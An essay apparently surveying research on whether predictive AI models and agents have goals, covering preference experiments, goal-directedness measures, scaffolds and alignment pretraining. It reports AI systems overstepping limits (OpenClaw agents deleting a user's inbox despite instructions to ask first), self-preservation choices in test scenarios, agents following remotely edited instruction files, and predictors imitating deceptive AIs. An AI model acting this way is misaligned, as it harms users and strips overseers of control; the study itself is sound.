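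People who use this test disagree about base models. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex base model's behavior is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Frankish considers the same idea for chatbots but rejects it as useless in practice. To predict anything with it, he says, we would need to know in detail which words tend to follow which, and then we would just be describing what the system was designed to do. Even if Dung is right, a goal of predicting text accurately need not involve any preference about the world outside the text.

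### What happens inside, and how it got there

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that a desire is not just a pattern of behaviour but an internal state that stands for something in the world and plays the right part in producing what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models clearly have internal representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or an image of the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. The probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

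That result is a good answer to the view that text prediction explains everything a language model does. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, collects statements of this view, including one by Demszky and colleagues that language models "simply predict the next phrase or sentence". He replies that such arguments are often too quick, because describing a mechanism doesn't make a higher-level description redundant. For example, a chess engine can be accurately described both as doing arithmetic and as trying to win. Othello-GPT also shows that learning to predict text can produce an internal model of whatever the text is about.

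But the sceptics have a stronger case about desires than about beliefs. Othello-GPT's map of the board records where the pieces are without favouring either colour. The model tended to produce legal moves, but legal moves aren't necessarily good ones. As far as this evidence goes, Othello-GPT fits the premise's description of a predictor that has something like beliefs but no desire-like states.

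Dung rates agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). He writes that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, and that language models without extra equipment lack efficacy because they only supply text for people to act on. Both verdicts are reasonable, but the first is about whether a model starts acting on its own, the second is about what it has the means to do, and neither bears on steering.

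His distinction between habitual and goal-directed control is more useful. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. A system under goal-directed control represents how valuable an outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it, and uses both to choose what to do. Psychologists test which kind of control an animal is using by devaluing the outcome. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes that food unappealing to it. A rat under goal-directed control presses less the next time it sees the lever, whereas a rat acting from habit keeps pressing.

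On planning, Dung follows the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who looks for a learned sensitivity to *instrumental value*. A system has this sensitivity if it has learned to treat an outcome as worth achieving because it makes a later, desired outcome possible. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, tends to produce this sensitivity because the system learns to maximise its total reward over many steps, which sometimes requires accepting less now to get more later.

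This criterion separates the three kinds of system better than the others do. A base model's training scores each prediction against text that already exists, so a prediction earns nothing by making later ones easier. When a company trains a chatbot on ratings of whole replies, the opening words of a reply can be worth choosing for what they lead to, though only within that reply. An agent trained with rewards on long tasks has every opportunity to learn that a dull intermediate step is worth taking. (Whether training also produces goals that nobody intended is a further question.)

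### A number for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises some utility function than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. There is cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose the utility U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We first need to know how something that wanted cheese would behave if it were less than perfectly competent:

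π_β(d | s) = e^(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β·E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is the move, and the sum runs over all the available moves d′. β measures how reliably the imagined cheese-seeker does what is best for it. At β = 0 it moves at random, and when β is large it almost always makes the best move. The formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, hence the name "maximum entropy". It therefore assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and the level of success.

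For a single decision with n options, the measure is then:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

π is the mouse's actual behaviour, and E_π is an average over what it actually does. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69, at which the formula also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. For a coin-flip prediction it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, and that is the mouse's score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the most that is possible with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts it equally well.

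The measure has some sensible properties. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Easier goals also give lower scores. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and scored a perfect policy at each size. The scores fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it by accident.

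The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses. If they include the system's own actions, Karnofsky's complaint about utility functions applies in full, because any system that behaves predictably enough gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the researcher leaves out what the system is really pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for anything much bigger than a grid.

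MEG also cannot distinguish steering from influence that happens to be useful. Suppose the chemical tank is too hot half the time, and people leave whenever its thermometer reads high. Let the utility be +1 if people leave a hot tank or stay near a cool one, and −1 otherwise. An accurate thermometer always gets +1, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, even though it isn't steering anyone. To tell the two apart, we have to change the consequences, as before, or examine the system's internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues mention both as possible ways forward.

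### What current models choose

Most recent experiments offer a model pairs of options and check whether its choices fit a consistent ranking. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model do the task it had picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output. The difference was larger in more capable models.

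In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues wrote some to fit texts that models had produced when told to write whatever they liked. Nearly every model ranked these "leisure" questions highest. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the favourite 97% of the time. More capable models also made fewer circular choices, in which they chose A over B, B over C and then C over A.

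Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Several models strongly favoured options in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the link between capability and consistency held up moderately well for questions (the correlation went from −0.67 to −0.60), but it mostly disappeared for a set of professional tasks. The leisure result also has a simple explanation. If a question is built from the sort of text that models write anyway, choosing it may show only that its answer is very probable text.

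Other studies also find rankings that are mostly stable but sensitive to presentation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran six standard consistency tests from economics. They found that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their intensity doesn't, though this shows only when the model is close to indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. With horizons of one to five years, models from several families often changed their answer when the two options swapped places, which in a person would suggest little real preference.

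If a model's answers change with the wording of a question, though, that doesn't always count against its having a preference. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), four large models ranked films in much the same order however they were asked about their preferences, with correlations of about 0.85. When they were asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings fell to about 0.3. A film critic would also answer these two questions differently, because the first is about the critic's own taste and the second is about the audience's.

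### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A consistent ranking is a desire-like state only if it makes the system select outputs that bring about the things it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

Researchers first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, so the preferences were very coherent. The researchers then gave each model writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. Half the time the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and otherwise from the bottom third. A panel of other models compared entries written for top-third and bottom-third outcomes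 without knowing which was which.

The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard.

When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models' entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. This suggests that the models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, as they might have if they didn't believe in it. The drop could be steering, if the models were trying to keep money from a bad cause. It could also be a half-hearted refusal, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

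This is the best evidence against treating the rankings as desires. A model that consistently says it would rather save lives in one country than in another, and then does nothing extra to save them, is like the Humean machine that has a complete theory of ethics and no motive to follow it. But the result covers only the quality of short pieces of writing, and Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did carry over to their advice about donations and to what they refused to do.

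A mismatch also appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting preferences to models' answers and using them to predict how the models play the final round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the payoff that the model took for itself.

### A preference inside the network

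Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and scored each task by how often the model picked it. They then trained a probe to estimate a task's score from the model's internal activity after it had read the task. On tasks the probe had not seen, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

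A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with preference, such as the topic. To test whether the pattern of activity their probe had found affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activity for one of the two tasks and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen, and nobody knows yet whether the difference comes from Qwen's size, its architecture or the method.

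The researchers also told Gemma to play an evil character. Gemma's probe scores were normally lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, but under the evil character this reversed. The scores from a second probe, based only on an analysis of the text, didn't reverse. So the first probe's scores seem to track what the current character favours, and not just what the task is about.

This comes closer to a desire-like state than anything in the purely behavioural studies, because it is internal and, in Gemma at least, causes the choice. But it determines only which of two tasks the model does next, and the experiment doesn't show the model taking a series of steps to get the task it prefers.

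There is some evidence that language model agents represent goals internally during longer tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a target. Probes recovered a rough map from the network, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A representation of the target's location would be useful to a system that wants to reach it, but it is a belief-like state, and the task supplied the goal.

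### Prompts and imitation

The most common objection to all of these experiments is that the prompt or the training text produces the result. Language models learn from text by people, who dislike tedious work and have views about which lives to save, so a good imitation of a person will express such preferences too. A slightly different prompt may lead the model to imitate a different person, with different preferences. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

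They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the behaviour. The work on Gemma fits the first reply better. Gilg and colleagues found that different characters share some of the machinery for preferences, but found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying them all.

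Whether a preference is real or imitated has limited importance for the safety argument, because an imitation can have the same effects. An actor who plays a chess champion in a real game has to find good moves. Similarly, if a chatbot imitates a skilled salesman and a real customer says she cares about price and not speed, a good imitation will change its pitch. The chatbot is then steering her, since its words depend on what is likely to work on her. The imitation may break down in situations unlike anything in the training text, where a real salesman would find some other way to make the sale, but elsewhere it has the same effect on the customer.

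So the objection concerns whose goals a chatbot pursues and how long they last, but it doesn't show that the premise holds for chatbots. It supports the premise better for base models, which take up any character that the text suggests and drop it when the text changes. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models and could not tell which preferences come from the original training on text. Zhou and Ackerman, and Gilg and colleagues, tested only models that had been trained further as assistants. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence about base models, the systems closest to the pure predictor in the safety argument.

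## How does a system that only predicts come to act?

People usually act on a predictor's forecasts themselves or write a program to do it for them. A very short program is enough to make a predictor with no goals part of a system that pursues one.

### A forecast and one line of code

Suppose a hospital has to get a blood sample to a laboratory across town by noon. A predictor trained on delivery records estimates each option's chance of arriving in time: 70% for the hospital's van, 90% for a motorcycle courier and 60% for a drone. If a dispatcher reads these numbers and rings the courier, she has made the decision. But a programmer could replace her with one line:

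`book(max(options, key=probability))`

The line finds the option with the highest probability and books it. The system now steers, because it picks the courier because of the likely result. If roadworks cut the courier's chances to 50%, the system would pick the van instead.

It is harder to say which part of the system has the desire-like state. The model doesn't seem to have it. If the programmer changes `max` to `min`, the system books the drone, the option most likely to be late, yet the model's three estimates stay the same. The code ranks success above failure, but it contains no information about roads or drones, so without the model it could not choose an option by its likely results. The dispatcher's wishes explain why that line of code exists, but the bookings would continue if she stopped caring about blood samples or left the hospital. The desire-like state therefore belongs to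 the whole system, which combines the code's ranking of outcomes with the model's information about how to reach them.

This matters because people make safety claims about models but use whole systems. As with the residents of Smallville, the whole system may have a desire-like state that the model lacks, so tests of the model alone cannot show that a product built on it is safe. Anyone who can get answers from the predictor can add the line, without retraining the model or having access to its internals. A developer who promises that a predictor will never act is therefore promising that none of its users will add the line.

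A system choosing among three familiar options can't do anything very surprising. The risk grows when a program generates the options, partly because picking the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose every option has a true 50% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 54% among three options, but about 69% among 10,000.

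Accurate predictions can cause trouble too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If a program always carried out the action whose predicted footage showed the happiest-looking people, it might choose one that only made them look happy on camera. The forecast would be correct, and the model would not have tried to deceive anyone.

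### Running a model in a loop

AI agents use a *scaffold*, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, keeps a memory and executes the model's outputs. The scaffold first sends the model a text containing the task and a list of tools, and the model continues the text. If the continuation includes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. For instance, the agents in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) had seven possible actions, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a short program. To write a file, the model produces only the text of the request, and the scaffold creates the file.

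The cycle continues until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on turns, time or spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that a loop without an effective limit can keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely.

In a language model agent, the model has a larger role than in the delivery system, where people wrote the options and the code chose between them. The model's text both proposes the next step and selects it, and the goal is usually a sentence in the task description. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even with a base model. If the text states certain goals, the continuation is a sample of what a person with those goals would presumably have written.

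Bengio and colleagues also argue that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal. A language model typically retains nothing between calls, but the scaffold's files can store that state. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, clearing each agent's session every hour but keeping the notes it had written. Afterwards these agents generally did better than newcomers at tasks such as building a tall tower, and deleting the notes on a technique made them worse at the task that required it. The model's own lack of memory is therefore weak evidence about what such a system can pursue over 30 hours.

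### Predicting what an agent would do

A program can also get its actions by having a model predict what some agent would do next and then doing it. An early and very clear case is the *Decision Transformer* of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021). They trained a network of the same type as language models on records of behaviour in games and simulated robots. At each time step t, a record contains the situation, the action taken and the "return-to-go", which is the total reward from that step to the end:

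R̂_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

The network learned to predict each action from what came before it. To use it, a person enters a starting situation and a desired return. A short loop executes the predicted action, reduces the desired return by the reward received, and runs the network again to predict the next action.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the shortest path through a network of points, where the reward is −1 at every point except the goal. The training data consisted of random walks. If a walk took two more steps to reach the goal from a given point, its return at that point was −2, and if it took nine, −9. When the program enters the highest possible return, the model predicts what walkers did when they reached the goal fastest, and executing these predictions produces a shortest path. The preference for short paths comes from the return that the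 program enters, since the model was never rewarded for short paths in training.

On a set of simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, the method averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading conventional method and 46.4 for simple imitation of the records. Those records came from programs with some skill, so the results do not show that random behaviour is generally enough to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the approach's central limitation as difficulty with "trajectory stitching", or joining the good parts of different recorded runs. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews later versions in which users can also specify what they want through demonstrations or future states.

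Language models can predict a far wider range of agents, because people with all sorts of goals wrote the text they learned from. The pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators* (2022), compares such a model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a hunting animal and a falling rock. The goals belong to characters in the text, and the model will continue a hero's plans as readily as a villain's. The "prediction orthogonality thesis", as janus calls it, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limits of the model's power.

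A predicted agent can behave differently from a real one with the same goal. Stories about ambitious villains often end in their downfall, so a good prediction of the villain may include the mistake that ruins him. But if a program sends the emails the villain writes before that mistake, real people will receive them.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar distinction between the model and the characters it plays, and compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. In one example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, which claims to have thought of an object, answers the questions and finally reveals a plausible one. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. By analogy, a chatbot playing a schemer need not have settled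 on a plan.

A model's lack of a fixed character is less reassuring once it has a scaffold, the software that gives it memory and tools. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot in a guessing game could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden note. A memory file can fix a character's plan in the same way, since every later prediction has to be a plausible continuation of the plan. They also think that once a chatbot can use email or a bank account, the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". If a chatbot playing a fraudster persuades a user to send real money, the user is harmed whether or not the fraudster was only a role.

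Their account concerns base models, and they warn that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after further training with rewards. Most agents in use today have had such training, so the idea that these agents are like an actor with no aims of its own is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

### Asking for the work of a powerful AI

The choice of which agent to predict can itself be dangerous. Suppose researchers want to know how to make advanced AI safe. They give a very good predictor the title page of a paper, dated next year, that fully solves the problem, and have it predict the rest. Hubinger and colleagues worry about who the predictor will predict as the paper's author.

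They compare this with chess. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, the best explanation was almost certainly that a computer had. Similarly, the better the work someone asks a predictor to continue, the more likely the predictor is to attribute it to an AI, which might want to manipulate its readers.

This can happen even if the predictor assigns such an AI a very low probability. Suppose, for example, that it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to people writing a full solution by next year, and a 1 in 2,000 chance to a deceptive AI publishing something that looks like one. Once it conditions on the paper existing, a deceptive AI is five times as likely as people to have written it. The predictor will then probably write what it predicts a deceptive AI would write.

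The predictor would not be trying to manipulate anyone, and it need not be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence, even though the researcher would have only human abilities. They suggest asking instead for predictions of human work in situations where powerful AIs are absent. This becomes harder as the requests become more ambitious, because a human is less likely to have produced the work. A predicted agent can therefore have a harmful goal that nobody wrote down, because the most likely author has that goal.

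### When a classifier plays chess

Bengio and colleagues contrast a goal-directed chess program with a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) trained only to give accurate probabilities. But someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves. If a person then labels its top-rated output a "move" instead of a "rating", the classifier is playing chess, although nothing inside it has changed.

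Defenders of the contrast can answer that the goal is in the code that selects the top-rated move, where anyone can read and change it. We can test this by comparing two programs. The first has a classifier that estimates White's chance of winning after each possible move, and a line of code that plays the move with the highest estimate. The second is a network that learned through rewards to output winning moves directly. Changing "highest" to "lowest" would make the first program play to lose, without any change to the classifier. The second has no such line, so reversing its goal would probably require retraining.

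So relabelling the outputs does create a player, but the player is the whole program, and its goal is easier to remove than the reward-trained network's. We would miss this difference if we counted a classifier as just as much of an agent as the network.

The swap is simplest for a single decision, though. White's chance of winning after a move depends on how White plays later. If the classifier forecasts this particular program's results, its estimates must change when the program starts choosing the worst moves. They can stay the same only if they describe other players, such as grandmasters. When a system chooses a series of actions by predicting its own future success, those predictions therefore depend partly on the goal the rest of the system pursues.

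We also can't tell from reading the goal how the program will pursue it. Someone who reads "play the move with the highest chance of winning" learns very little about which moves to expect. In chess this is harmless because the rules limit what the program can do. But the program that picked the action with the happiest camera footage also had a readable goal, and reading it would not have revealed that the program would stage the footage.

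Another problem is that the written task may not fully determine what a language model agent does. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes experiments in simulated households, science laboratories and online shops. The researchers interrupted agents partway through, replaced the task with a meaningless placeholder and left the record of earlier steps in place. The agents often kept acting, in some cases after acknowledging that the task was missing. The earlier steps, or habits from training, were evidently enough to prompt another step.

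The answer about readable code is therefore good for the delivery system and the chess classifier. It is much weaker for a language model in a loop, where the goal is a sentence the model must interpret, and for a predicted agent whose goals the model has inferred from hints.

### What sets a model running

None of these systems has to start anything on its own. As janus observes, a language model typically sits behind an interface and computes only in response to a prompt. The prompt doesn't have to come from a person.

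OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents continuously on a user's computer, calls the model on a timer. The default interval is 30 minutes, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). At each "heartbeat", OpenClaw sends the agent a prompt with instructions to read a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw hides from the user. The prompt reproduced in *MacAgentBench* (2026) also includes an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". Users can also schedule separate jobs for particular times.

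Whether this counts as self-starting depends on whether we treat the timer as part of the system. The timer is an external trigger for the model, but to the user it is part of the agent, which therefore starts work without being asked.

The person who installed the timer doesn't always control what it leads to. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by adding a checklist entry that has them fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The agents then check the feed and perhaps comment or post, because the file tells them to. Whoever edits that file can change what all of these agents do the next time they fetch it. In another experiment on Moltbook, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a schedule started each agent every 20 minutes to work through the same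 seven steps, which came to about 400 sessions per agent in a week. Such an agent looks very active to other users, but this activity isn't evidence of a drive to socialise.

Other triggers leave more decisions to the agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session that began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks from built-in routines, under a policy that barred it from making payments or publishing anything. In *CORAL* (2026), agents can change how often certain prompts interrupt them and add new prompts. A model's output in one call can then determine when the next call comes.

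Agents can also prompt each other to act. The long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) were almost entirely reactive at first. As more of them joined, they reacted increasingly to one another but still initiated little activity themselves. This may be partly because their default instructions stated that they had no independent goals.

A system that never needs a new request can do damage before anyone notices. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that OpenClaw agents deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. They did so despite instructions to pause and ask first, and she had to run to the computer to stop them.

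### What agents do without a task

A model can take up projects even when the scaffold that keeps calling it gives it no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models this way three times each, for ten cycles per run. In seven runs the agents took up projects, in four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in seven they philosophised about their own nature. One agent running OpenAI's o3 outlined how ant colonies behave, invented a routing algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and then found four bugs in the code.

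Cloos and colleagues' island agents were at least as busy. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 built towers, spelled out names in blocks, tested the island's physics and invented sports, including a version of bowling with a rock. Some also rested. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, one agent said it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered each further prompt with a single full stop.

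Neither experiment shows a model starting by itself, since the agents that explored were in effect following instructions. Szeider's scaffold called the model again after every reply, and its prompt included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". The island agents received the word "Begin" and an automatic prompt to continue whenever they stopped, and in the main runs a file described them as curious and easily bored.

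Agents did much less when the prompts were barer and the models were mostly smaller and older. Kozachek and Srivastava put ten models in simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and gave them records that contained real problems to solve. The prompts were "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." and an invitation to explore and decide what to do. The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a short summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent said it needed an instruction.

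Many of the agents that produced nothing kept listing and rereading files until they ran out of turns. This activity showed little sign of being directed toward a goal, and it continued only because the scaffold kept calling the model.

Models also behaved differently when given the same prompt. In the simulated offices, the share of runs that produced something ranged from none for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. When the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the real problems in 87% of runs, while the nine other models did so in about 3%. In Szeider's experiment, GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all three of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 took up philosophy in all three of its runs. Because every model had the same scaffold and prompt, these differences show that what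 an agent does without an assigned task depends heavily on what its model learned in training.

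## Can goals arise in a system that was built without them?

In the systems described so far, the goal came from outside the model: a line of code, a sentence in a task description or a character in the text. The safety argument would face a more serious problem if a model could develop a goal that nobody had given it. According to one well-known argument, no machine can do this by itself.

### Productive desires

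In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a specialised AI cannot turn itself into a general agent, one able to act in many kinds of situation. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps a traveller reach a destination but doesn't provide one.

They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it gives rise to a desire for whatever food the rabbit finds. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, has only the unproductive desire to reach a winning position on a digital board. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

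Jebari and Lundborg count "maximize the number of paper clips" as a very productive desire, though it sounds as narrow as winning at chess. If a machine with this desire learned that people would try to stop it, it could form a desire to remove the threat. It would also learn chess if beating AlphaZero led to more paperclips. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no amount of skill at chess will lead it to want paperclips.

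Jebari and Lundborg base their argument on a difference between how beliefs and desires change. A person who believes that it is raining can check by looking out of the window. Nothing she sees there can make her want rain unless she already wants something connected with it, such as a healthy garden. In their phrase, desires can only be "reinforced from within". A new desire must therefore come from an older one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, and a narrow desire can produce only narrower ones. They conclude that a specialised AI will never become a general agent merely by improving itself, which they say Bostrom considers possible.

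If this is right, a pure predictor looks even safer than AlphaZero, since it has no desires from which to derive others.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument leads to a regress, because if desires come only from earlier desires, it is unclear how a system gets its first desire in any domain. He thought Jebari and Lundborg had conflated two processes. A system can derive a new desire by working out how to satisfy an old one, or it can acquire a desire because something alters the system itself.

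Ngo's example was a network that learns to play the computer game StarCraft. Before training, it has no desires. An algorithm called an optimiser then adjusts the network's internal numbers over many games until the network plays to win. The network didn't reason its way to the desire to win from an earlier desire. AlphaZero's desire for winning positions arose in a similar way.

Ngo pointed out that we can describe such a case in two ways. If the agent is the network alone, its desire came from outside, from the optimiser. If the agent is the network and the optimiser together, it began without general agency and could develop it from within, given a complex enough training environment. Whether a goal arose "spontaneously" therefore depends on where we draw the agent's boundary, and that choice is fairly arbitrary.

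Jebari and Lundborg could answer that a network with an optimiser attached is already a general agent, because the optimiser can adjust it to many circumstances. Ngo anticipated this answer and pointed out that Bostrom's example of spontaneous emergence was an evolutionary search, which is itself an optimiser, so on this view Bostrom was never describing a specialised system that became general. Ngo also thought it too much of a stretch to call a simple, blind optimisation process a *general* agent, even if it can produce one.

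Ngo also objects to some of Jebari and Lundborg's terminology. They write that a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a threshold. Ngo would not call this a desire, because the same usage would let us credit rocks with desires. They also call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its one goal, but Ngo argues that by that standard a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent too. He does agree with them that intelligence and agency are separate.

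### What survives

Ngo's reply doesn't refute Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion, because they allow for outside influences, and the abstract of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* specifies self-improvement as the process they rule out. But once training counts as an outside influence, their conclusion doesn't limit what training can produce, and all modern language models are trained.

They seem right that reasoning about means cannot supply a first end. This claim is close to Sinhababu's stronger version of the Humean theory, though anti-Humeans would argue that beliefs about value can supply one. If the claim is true, a trained predictor with fixed weights will not start wanting things just because people ask it more questions or give it more facts.

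The claim that derived desires are always narrower is more doubtful. Suppose a programmer gives a chess program information about its own power supply and the ability to send emails. The program can't win if someone switches it off, so its old desire for a winning position could now produce a desire to stop people from doing that. How productive a desire is depends partly on what else the system knows and can do. Jebari and Lundborg would probably reply that real machines have more specific desires than we assume. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, only turns at a random angle when it bumps into something, and has no desire for a clean floor. That is a fair description of a robot whose programmers wrote the rule, but nobody writes such rules for a large neural network, so we have to find out what it has learned.

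Jebari and Lundborg also describe a machine that is general from the start without its makers realising. "Iron Ore AI" desires to produce pig iron, but has so little intelligence that it looks specialised. As it improves, it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements and starts planning to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg think only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build such a machine, but they leave a thorough defence of this claim for elsewhere. Their confidence would be reasonable if engineers wrote desires into machines directly, but in training, engineers choose what to score, and the optimiser keeps whatever internal states lead to a good score.

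### Learning from people who want things

Language models learn from text written by people with goals. A tenant who writes to her landlord about a deposit wants her money back, and a model that can infer this will predict her next sentence better than one that can't. Prediction on fixed data therefore favours representing the writer's goals accurately. If the tenant gives up halfway through the letter, the most accurate continuation reflects that, and a model that kept pursuing the money would score worse.

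*On the functional self of LLMs* observes that a base model has no apparent reason to identify with any of the people it has learned to predict. It can still learn what kind of character to expect in a given role, including that of an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the material about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. One action was always misaligned in a way that would help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

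The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. On questions about situations the invented documents did not cover, those about well-behaved AIs still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AIs made no difference.

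These models had received no rewards, so training on prediction alone can produce a system that chooses self-preservation nearly half the time when it plays an AI. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. On that reading, the models had learned a belief about how AIs in general behave. The belief becomes dangerous once a scaffold carries out the predictions. However, the test only asked the models to choose between two written options, and did not show a model taking steps to preserve itself.

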